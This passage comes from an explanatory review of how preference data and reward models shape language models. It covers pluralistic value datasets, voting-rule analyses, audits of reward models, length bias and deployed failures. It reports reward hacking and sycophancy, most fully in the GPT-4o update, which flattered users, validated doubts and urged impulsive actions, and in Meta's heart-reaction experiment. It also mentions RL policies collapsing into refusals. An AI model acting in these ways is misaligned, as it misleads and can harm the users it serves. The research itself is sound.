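Across the fine-tuning methods and both model sizes, win rates generally rose from near chance to about 70–90%, but were 55–70% for secular-rational values. Sampling from 21 models helped with traditional and survival values, but much less than asking one model for diverse responses.

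The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, with the judge scoring the policy's responses directly. When they trained for traditional or survival values with independently sampled candidates, the policies tended to collapse into refusals, and some answered "no" to almost everything. Raising the KL penalty prevented this, but the penalties then often differed between datasets, so the DPO results are the cleaner comparison.

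An AI judge supplied both the labels and the scores in this experiment, so no people took part. Using one judge isolates the effect of the candidates, but it doesn't show that people with traditional values would like the resulting model. The judge also favored the same value every time, while people in the survey often varied their choices.

The researchers also chose the value dimensions, although they first ran a smaller study in which about 1,000 people could describe the responses they wanted. Candidate responses that differ in religious content may still be alike in humour, frankness or depth, and people's choices among them would then not show their preferences about those qualities.

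### Who made the choices

Zhang and colleagues then used this method to collect a dataset called Community Alignment. The table compares it with PRISM and the helpful-and-harmless data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic.

| | Anthropic | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | Choices not linked to individuals | 75, by birth | 5 |
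| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| People per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The judgements in a dataset can be less varied than the number of annotators suggests. Most of Anthropic's comparisons came from 28 of its 115 annotators. PRISM's participants were all English speakers from one crowdworking site. They were disproportionately white, Western and educated, although the dataset includes samples matched to the British and American censuses. Community Alignment's annotators needed some English to follow the instructions, and their demographics missed the researchers' targets, but a subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

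PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated up to four models' responses on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to simulate what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the wider population liked less. Among Americans, groups of 100 white participants chose well for the population as a whole, but non-white participants did worse than when a representative group of 100 chose. Even the most popular model was an American participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown beside three others picked at random.

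These results show that it matters who makes the choices, but varied participants aren't enough. PRISM recruited people who disagree about religion and politics, but the responses they chose between, generated by 21 models, expressed similar values.

Another problem is that a developer can't tell from a single label whether it is a mistake or a minority view. Having several people judge the same prompt helps with this. But if ten people split 6–4, the developer still can't tell whether they form two firm camps or hardly care either way. Collecting many choices from each person helps, because firm camps should divide the same way on related prompts. Community Alignment has both overlapping annotators and many choices per person, which makes it more useful than the other two datasets for studying disagreement.

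### One reward model for people who disagree

Even with the right candidates and the right people, developers usually fit a single reward model to all the choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse the effect of this when the choices depend on hidden context, which is anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity.

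They prove that the fitted model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The reason lies in the Bradley-Terry loss. At its minimum, every response a satisfies

average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of P(a chosen over b)

The left side is the win rate that the reward model predicts for a, and the right side is a's win rate in the data. A response with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher reward. The result assumes that the data is unlimited and that labellers see every pair equally often.

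Suppose people rank three replies to the grieving user as follows.

| Reply | Rank among 60% of people | Rank among the other 40% | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 1st | 3rd | 60% |
| Balanced | 2nd | 1st | 70% |
| Religious | 3rd | 2nd | 20% |

A majority likes the secular reply best, and that reply beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But the reward model scores the balanced reply about 0.3 points higher than the secular one. If the reference policy gives the three replies equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the balanced reply 95% of the time.

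Many people would consider that a fair compromise, since nobody ranks the balanced reply last. But changing how candidates are sampled can change which reply wins, even if nobody's opinion changes. If the religious reply never appears, the data contain only comparisons between the secular and balanced replies. The secular reply wins these by 60 to 40, so it gets the higher reward. It also wins if labellers see each pair that includes the religious reply less than half as often as the pair that doesn't.

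Labellers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to like the balanced reply least, its average win rate would fall to 40%, and the secular reply would win.

Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college and could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning it adds 10 points of utility for the 20% of users who are poor and subtracts 1 point for everyone else, because it wastes their time. Average utility rises by 1.2 points, but 80% of users prefer an answer without the grant, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher. They prove that in general no algorithm can recover average utility from such comparisons alone.

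Even when people disagree, the reward model ranks responses by average utility if opinions scatter around the average independently and in the same way for every response. Disagreement can distort the ranking when some responses divide people much more than others do, as religious replies probably would.

### Learning a distribution of rewards

One remedy is for the reward model to output a distribution of scores for each response. In one version of distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the model outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s, and predicts

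P(A chosen over B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Unlike epistemic uncertainty, this spread needn't shrink as comparisons accumulate, because it represents differences in what people want. The formula treats the scores of A and B as independent, although the same person judges both.

The researchers tested the approach on Anthropic's data, in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained the reward model without indicating which criterion each labeller had used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A distributional model that scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. The hidden context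 was the labellers' instructions, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles people with different values.

A more recent experiment with human ratings suggests that disagreement is worth keeping in the data. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compared ways of combining several people's ratings before training. Keeping every rating reduced the model's toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, compared with 0.158 for a majority vote and 0.039 for using only unanimous ratings. Averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229, so keeping minority opinions separate added little to the benefit of counting them.

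The main objection is that a distribution doesn't determine whom the model should please, so a developer must still choose how to turn it into a decision. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) raises this question about all methods that model disagreement. Using the 1st percentile gives small groups nearly a veto, which makes more sense for dangerous instructions than for a disagreement about religion.

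### A reward for each person

Personalised methods avoid some of these conflicts by giving different people different responses. Many learn a few shared reward functions and estimate how much weight each person puts on each one, which takes far fewer comparisons than fitting a separate reward model for everyone. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that such methods need a diverse group of users to identify the shared functions. The method can't learn a function for religious content if nobody in the data cares about it, or if none of the candidate responses are religious.

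In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalisation on 530 of the original PRISM participants, who returned two years later. The researchers had trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on everyone's pooled PRISM choices, and another version that also learned a code for each person. Participants talked to both without knowing which was which, along with the untuned model and one that had a written description of them in its prompt.

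After the first response, participants' favourite was the personalised version in 31.8% of trials, the pooled version in 28.5%, and the untuned model in 22.0%. After full conversations, they rated the personalised version 5.8 points above the untuned model on a 100-point scale and the pooled version 4.3 points above it, so pooled training gave about three quarters of the improvement. Personalisation may have added so little partly because half the participants in the full PRISM dataset had made 19 comparisons or fewer, among candidate responses that seldom differed in values.

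People may reward traits that aren't good for them. An AI grader scored both fine-tuned models 0.5 points higher than the others on a ten-point scale for sycophancy, and 0.6 points higher for acting like a friend. Participants rated responses with these traits higher, even after the researchers adjusted for length. The ratings came from single conversations, so they don't measure the effects of months of flattery.

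The experiment also tested whether simulated users can stand in for real ones, as they do in much of the research on personalisation. GPT-4o read each participant's profile and actual conversations, then ranked the four models on that person's behalf. It picked the person's favourite 40% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. On average, the simulated users nearly reproduced people's preferences among the models, but they got the most important comparison for personalisation wrong by ranking the pooled version above the personalised one.

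### Choosing another voting rule

If one policy has to serve everyone, developers can replace Borda count with a different rule from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy to win as often as possible against whichever rival policy does best against it. In the grief example, the secular reply beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so with no KL limit the policy would always give that reply, and the other 40% of people would always get their last choice.

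In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compare methods by their distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the method achieves. They assume that each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 multiplied by a number k. The larger k is, the more consistently people choose the option they prefer.

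For large k, Nash learning has a distortion of about k/2, while RLHF has a distortion of at least about k even without a KL limit. With a limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with k. It can be unbounded even for a fixed k if the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently. Negatively correlated sampling creates such pairs, so it could increase RLHF's worst-case distortion even as it lets people express more of their preferences. These worst-case results don't measure how either method performs with typical users.

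Nash learning can't avoid the loss either. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about k/2. When k is 5, the exact limit is 2.53, so even the best method could achieve as little as 39% of the highest average utility. A choice between two responses reveals too little about how much the person cares. Ratings like those in PRISM reveal more, but they are harder to compare between people, since one person may give an 80 where another who feels the same gives a 60.

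## Audits: what trained reward models reward

Auditing a trained reward model takes far less compute than training a policy against it, and an audit can include responses that no labeller saw.

### Which features raise the score

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two 435-million-parameter reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The earlier model was trained on three datasets and the later one on the same three plus Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless comparisons, so the differences between them show roughly what Anthropic's data changed.

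GPT-4 Turbo labelled the responses in 160,800 of those comparisons for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the qualities that Anthropic wanted. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, were possible side effects. The researchers then fitted the regression

reward = constant for the pair + sum of the weights of the features present + error

Each pair has its own constant, so the weights depend only on differences between two responses to the same prompt. The weight on harmlessness was −0.85 in the earlier model and 2.09 in the later one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 2.09 gives the harmless response an 89% chance of being chosen. The weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, which still gives the more eloquent of two otherwise similar responses a 69% chance. The method can't detect features that aren't on the list, and it depends on GPT-4's labels,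 some of which differed from another model's.

The paper's best-known figure is an "alignment resistance" of 26%, the share of pairs in which the later model gave the higher score to the response the labeller had rejected.

| Which model agreed with the human choice | Share of all pairs | How often GPT-4 agreed with the human choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 48% | 86% |
| Only the later one | 26% | 74% |
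| Only the earlier one | 8% | 47% |
| Neither | 18% | 34% |

The last two rows add up to the 26%. The abstract reports this figure for the parts of the dataset where GPT-4 disagreed with people, but the body of the paper calculates it over all 160,800 pairs. GPT-4's labels showed no difference between the two responses in 73% of pairs, so the last column applies only to the rest.

The later model had trained on this dataset, so 26% isn't its error rate on new comparisons. The figure also doesn't count only the reward model's mistakes, since a perfect reward model would still disagree with 25% of the labels if half the pairs were toss-ups. On most of the disputed pairs where GPT-4 picked one response, its choice matched the reward model's. This suggests that some of the human labels were careless or arbitrary, although both models could be making the same mistake.

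In another test, a small language model rewrote a random 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping their meaning. Agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features tested, only tone had a statistically significant effect. When the chosen response became less positive, the odds of a new disagreement rose by 13%.

### Scoring every one-word answer

SEAL tested responses that were already in a dataset, or close variants of them. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, instead had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for the models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2, including words, word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer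 code.

Sampled test sets miss most of these replies because they contain only what some model or person happened to write. RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models, has 5,970 responses, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). Even if all of them were sampled from one policy for the same prompt, a reply that the policy gives once in a million samples would have only a 0.6% chance of appearing. An exhaustive search scores that reply however rare it is. It also finds replies that the reward model undervalues, an error that online collection seldom corrects.

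Two models from the same developer gave different results. The one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, followed by words such as "felicity" and "wonder", while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence. The Llama model gave its lowest scores mainly to fragments of code, but it also gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary. Christian and colleagues suspect that reward models learn to penalize the names of minority groups themselves because those names appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected responses of preference datasets.

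They also compared the models with EloEverything, a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. Excluding ties, the average model ordered about 64% of pairs the same way as the website's users, and two models agreed with each other on about 78%. The users' choices placed "Black people" around 200th of some 7,500 items, while the models ranked the same item around 6,600th on average. The users weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models didn't, so some disagreement is expected, but these differences less easily explain a gap of more than 6,000 places.

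Llama's vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token replies, so scoring every possible longer reply is impractical. The researchers instead started from an arbitrary string and repeatedly swapped tokens to raise the score. For the small Gemma model, this search found that "LIFE." preceded by the asterisks that mark bold text scored 4.9 points above the best single token. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would have to prefer the longer reply more than 99% of the time to justify that gap. This kind of search can miss the highest-scoring reply, so the reward model may have worse errors than those it finds.

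### Values inherited from the base model

The difference between "love" and "freedom" seems to come from the base models, the language models that developers turned into reward models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using words that psychologists had sorted into agency, such as "success" and "skills", and communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". Across 27 positive prompts, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

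The underlying language models had the same leanings before they were trained on preferences to become reward models. When asked for the greatest thing ever, Llama models gave relatively more probability to "Freedom" and Gemma models to "Love". This held in all 21 pairings tested, with models of 1 to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers tested whether preference data removes the difference by training pairs of reward models, one from each family, on identical comparisons with identical settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then persisted. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A reward model built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both others after 100,000. Another developer's pair still differed after more than 630,000, but that developer's training method was designed to preserve more of the original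 language model.

A likely reason is that few comparisons bear on whether love is better than freedom. Where the data don't settle a question, the reward model extrapolates, and its base model influences how. An ensemble whose members share a base model would probably share these leanings. The tests used mostly one-word answers, so they don't measure how strongly the leanings affect the scores of ordinary, longer responses.

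### Length bias

Length is the best-studied example of a feature that correlates with quality in the data but diverges from it under optimisation. People tend to choose longer responses, partly because a thorough answer takes more words.

Suppose people like answers to the tomato question best at 300 words, and like them less the further they are from that length. The reference policy's answers average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 50. In about 95% of pairs, both answers are shorter than 300 words, so if they are otherwise equal, people choose the longer one. A reward model that learns to add one point per 100 words will predict these choices well.

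Under KL-penalised training, the optimal policy's average length is then 200 + 25/β words. At β = 1 this is 225 words, which is an improvement. At β = 0.1 it is 450 words, which people like no better than 150. The reward model's rule was nearly right for the lengths in the data, but training produced lengths where it was badly wrong.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) measured length bias in a reward model trained in the standard way on about 80,000 comparisons. On the benchmark RM-Bench, the correlation between reward and length was 0.533. The paper's correction reduced it to 0.468, the lowest of any method tested. Length then accounted for 22% of the variation in rewards, down from 28%, so most of the association remained. Some of that association may not be bias, because the model may be rewarding content that makes good answers longer.

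This ambiguity makes it hard to correct rewards for length. One common method, described in *CoLD* (2025), subtracts the average reward of responses of similar length. If a 450-word answer has a reward of 4 and answers of about that length average 3.5, its corrected reward is 0.5. A 150-word answer with a reward of 2, where the average for its length is 1, gets a corrected reward of 1 and now ranks above the longer answer. But if the long answers scored well because they were more complete, the correction removes reward they deserved.

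Other methods carry the same risk. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports results for balancing lengths in the training data and for giving the reward model a separate output for length. Both methods weakened the correlation with length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. The paper's main argument is that correcting one bias can shift optimisation towards others, such as agreement with the user or overconfidence, because several such features correlate with quality in the data.

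A correction may also fail on unfamiliar responses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a correction to new data from RewardBench 2. For a Llama-based reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.369 to 0.441. For another model, it barely changed, from 0.296 to 0.305.

### Benchmark accuracy and results after training

Developers often compare reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark before choosing one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder benchmark and tests how well its scores predict practical results. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Most prompts come with one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25% on those. The best model in the paper scored 84.1% overall.

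The benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. The researchers used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, and benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with average task performance. The benchmark also tests how well a reward model picks the best of a few finished responses. Best-of-16 moves at most 1.8 nats from the reference policy, so the reward model mostly scores familiar kinds of response.

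The result was different when reinforcement learning (PPO) was used to train Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter policy, against 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the policy's average task score was 54.1. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but above a benchmark score of about 50%, higher scores made little difference. Reward models that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% all produced policies about as good as one trained with DPO, which averaged 60.3 on the tasks.

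The exceptions were reward models with a different origin from the policy. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model was built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, even though it shares a pretrained model with Tulu 3. It also dropped when the reward model was trained on a different mix of prompts. Some of the benchmark's highest scorers therefore hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model. The reward model may then share the biases of the policy it is supposed to correct.

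These experiments provide little evidence about overoptimisation, because the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs. A reward model that led to a collapse later in training could still look good. *R-Align* (2026) followed two reward models throughout training. They had similar benchmark scores, and the proxy reward rose steadily with both, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

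Other benchmarks vary in how well they predict results after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and found that accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in results. Accuracy on the paper's own benchmark, which tests cultural knowledge, explained more than 60%. A benchmark may need to resemble the intended use closely for its scores to predict these results.

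Another weakness of ordinary accuracy is that it counts all ranking errors equally, though some do no harm in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights errors by how much they are expected to harm a policy. The weighted accuracy usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with them was sometimes still weak.

### Accurate reward models that train slowly

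Theory shows that low test error doesn't guarantee low regret. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, add that even a reward model with no ranking errors can be a poor choice, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training speed also depends on the gaps between them.

Suppose the policy gives the tomato answers A, C and B a third of the time each, and their rewards are 3, 2 and 1. In the simplest kind of policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each response, training without a KL penalty changes that number at the rate

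probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward)

For A this is ⅓ × (3 − 2), or 0.33. If the rewards were 2.01, 2.00 and 1.99, the ranking would be just as accurate, but the rate would be 0.0033 and training would take 100 times as long. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 would fix this example, but it wouldn't help if the reward model also gave nonsense a score of −100, because most of its range would then cover responses the policy never gives.

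Razin and colleagues prove that for language models in general, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(variance of the reward over the starting policy's responses)^(−1/3)

This holds for the gold reward as well as the proxy. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises the minimum time tenfold.

The idea was tested on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with an open reward model supplying the gold reward. All the rewards were put on the same scale. The table shows four of the seven rewards used for training.

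| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on responses from an existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward with the gaps reduced | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The last of these raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first few passes through the prompts, training on a proxy could raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell, so accuracy still mattered. After one pass, the improvement in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Those figures come from a handful of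 reward models, one of which the researchers had deliberately made slow.

Benchmark results can also be misleading. Of the two proxies in the table, the one that did better on the existing dataset did worse on the policy's own responses, which it has to score in training. Reward variance depends on the policy too. When the researchers trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. For best-of-n, by contrast, the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

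### Whether a policy reaches the errors

An audit can find a response that the reward model overrates, but it can't show whether a policy in training will ever produce it. That depends on the policy's starting probabilities, the KL penalty and the path that training takes.

Suppose an audit finds a string that scores 3 points above ordinary responses, and the reference policy produces it once in a billion samples. The optimal policy would produce it about once in 50 million samples with β at 1, and more than 99.9% of the time with β at 0.1. But PPO has to sample a response before it can reinforce it. If the string's probability stayed at one in a billion, a run that drew ten million responses to that prompt would have only a 1% chance of seeing it once.

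The probability that the policy produces a reply the reward model wrongly favors may change during training, because the policy can approach some of these errors gradually. If each extra sentence raises the score slightly, training can reinforce slightly longer answers, then longer ones again. Training can't lead gradually to a strange string unless strings that partly resemble it also score well. This may be why length is a common problem, while many of the odd replies that auditors find never appear in a trained policy's output.

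Even the effect on response length varies with the reward model. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward largely by writing longer responses, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

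## Deployed systems: what happened when user approval became a reward

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the updated model flattered its users. This is the best-documented case of a reward going wrong in a deployed model.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

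In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), it described the training in more detail and admitted that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models against several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and used newer data.

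Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests of coding, mathematics, chat and personality generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it chose to rely on the favourable results over the testers' impressions.

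The user trial was a weak check because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the new reward was also based on thumbs ratings. A policy that had learned to get approval would do well in the trial whether or not its answers had improved. The testers' impressions were closer to an independent measure.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to treating problems with personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch even when user trials look good, and to letting some volunteers try certain models earlier. In its first account, the company promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in feedback but did not say how it would measure that satisfaction.

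### What OpenAI established and what it inferred

The dates, the contents of the update and the test results come from OpenAI's own records, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that the changes may have contributed to sycophancy in combination. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

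Changes that each look harmless could together have this result. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main reward but 1.5 points higher on user approval, and the reference policy gives the two equally often. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy depends on the weights as follows.

| Weight on the main reward | Weight on user approval | Flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
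| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 8% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 92% |

A developer who tested one small shift in the weights might see little harm, but three such shifts together would transform the model. These numbers are made up, and OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.

To establish the cause, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the thumbs signal and compare the two models. Neither account reports such an experiment. Lambert cites the episode in his chapter on overoptimisation, but OpenAI's explanation concerns a change in the objective, and nobody outside the company can see whether the gold reward first rose and then fell.

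The previous version may not be a clean comparison either. In a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report, which Low (2025) reposted under the title *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, unnamed people who worked on GPT-4o said that ChatGPT asked users to choose between two responses millions of times a day, and that OpenAI had trained the model on those choices. Prerelease versions with a lot of this training hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, although people liked them much more than expected. Some staff had warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe. If this is right, the version that OpenAI restored had also learned from user approval, so the April episode is a comparison of two mixtures of rewards.

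### What a thumbs-up leaves out

User ratings solve one coverage problem, because users rate the current model's responses to real prompts. The ratings cover people and the consequences of responses much less well.

Most users never rate a chatbot's replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) studied the Love Reaction, a heart emoji that users can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. About 0.1% of replies received one. The reactions clustered in certain uses, such as recommendations, personal writing and conversations in which users bonded with the chatbot, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

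Thumbs-up ratings can mislead a reward model if users are more likely to rate some kinds of reply than others. Suppose 60% of users find a frank reply more useful and 40% prefer a flattering one. If 1% of those who like the frank reply give it a thumbs-up, and 3% of those who like the flattering reply do, the frank reply gets a thumbs-up 0.6% of the time and the flattering one 1.2%. A reward model trained on these ratings would favour the flattering reply, even though most users find the frank one more useful.

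A separate problem is that users may rate a reply long before they know its effects. Someone who asks whether to leave a job can rate the reply within seconds but may not know for a year whether the advice was good. The Journal reported that some users had become delusional during long periods of using GPT-4o, and that families had sued OpenAI. OpenAI and others say it is still unclear how far chatbots cause such illness. Either way, a rating of one reply can't reflect what happens to the user months later. New ratings would only repeat the mistake, as with the convincing wrong answers described earlier.

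Some users also dispute that warmth is an error. When OpenAI released the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained about its colder tone that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. According to Fortune (2026), a small group was still pleading with OpenAI in February 2026 not to shut GPT-4o down. Their defense of GPT-4o in general isn't evidence that they wanted the withdrawn update. OpenAI said it took such feedback into account for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust the chatbot's warmth.

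OpenAI still uses user approval as a training signal. In December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the Journal reported. The company said it had adjusted its training to keep these signals from having too much influence, and that it balanced them with expert review.

### A live test with a control group

Meta's experiment provides the comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies, each labelled by whether it had received a Love Reaction. They raised the share of loved replies to 10%, because at the natural rate the data would have included only about a thousand. Every other reply was labelled 0, including good ones that the user hadn't reacted to.

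They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight on predicted Love Reactions. They randomly assigned Meta AI's users to one of the versions.

| Version | Weight on Love Reactions | Change in actual Love Reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% |
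| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% |

Because only one weight differed and users were assigned at random, the reward must have caused the increase. Each version answered at least a million prompts. With exactly a million prompts each and a baseline rate of 0.1%, the smaller increase would be about two standard errors and the larger one about six. At that baseline, a 28% increase would be about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies.

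The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further in the aggressive version. These scores came from offline evaluation, so the live test doesn't show whether users got worse answers. The paper's introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained, which only loosely matches its results.

When Han and colleagues put too much weight on Love Reactions, the model also began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often send hearts as they say goodbye and the reward model had learned to associate the two. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users seldom give refusals a Love Reaction. Filtering the data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

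Before anyone optimised against the reward model, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in Love Reactions across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot. None of those versions had been trained to earn Love Reactions. So although the correlation is good evidence that the reward model can predict Love Reactions for ordinary updates, it is poor evidence about what happens when they become the training target.

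Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. New users whose first-day rate of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This may only be because people who already like a chatbot send it more hearts, and continued use doesn't necessarily mean that users benefit.

### Tracing a reward inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of using the word "goblin" to a reward. Its use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI later found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of the word, which made "goblin" nearly 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere.

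OpenAI compared responses to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses with these words. Although this reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, the habit also spread to other responses, partly because OpenAI reused the model's outputs as training examples.

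This is stronger evidence about a cause than OpenAI offered for GPT-4o, because it compared rewards directly. But the post doesn't say whether the company had fitted that reward to human choices. The reward could have come from a language model following written instructions. The case therefore shows how a reward can reinforce an unintended feature, but we can't infer from it how often rewards learned from human preferences do so.

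Nobody can estimate that frequency from published cases. OpenAI described its two problems after the public had noticed them, and Meta removed the underlying rates from its paper. Developers have less reason to publish problems that users never saw, or preference rewards that worked as intended.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

Approval can also become a target outside a company's own product. LMArena, which now runs Chatbot Arena, asks visitors to vote between two anonymous models and uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into scores. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, describes the voters as model enthusiasts and notes that billions of dollars of investment now depend partly on the scores.

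*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can adapt their models to this audience. Software developers are overrepresented among the voters. A released sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, which would help them predict what voters would ask next.

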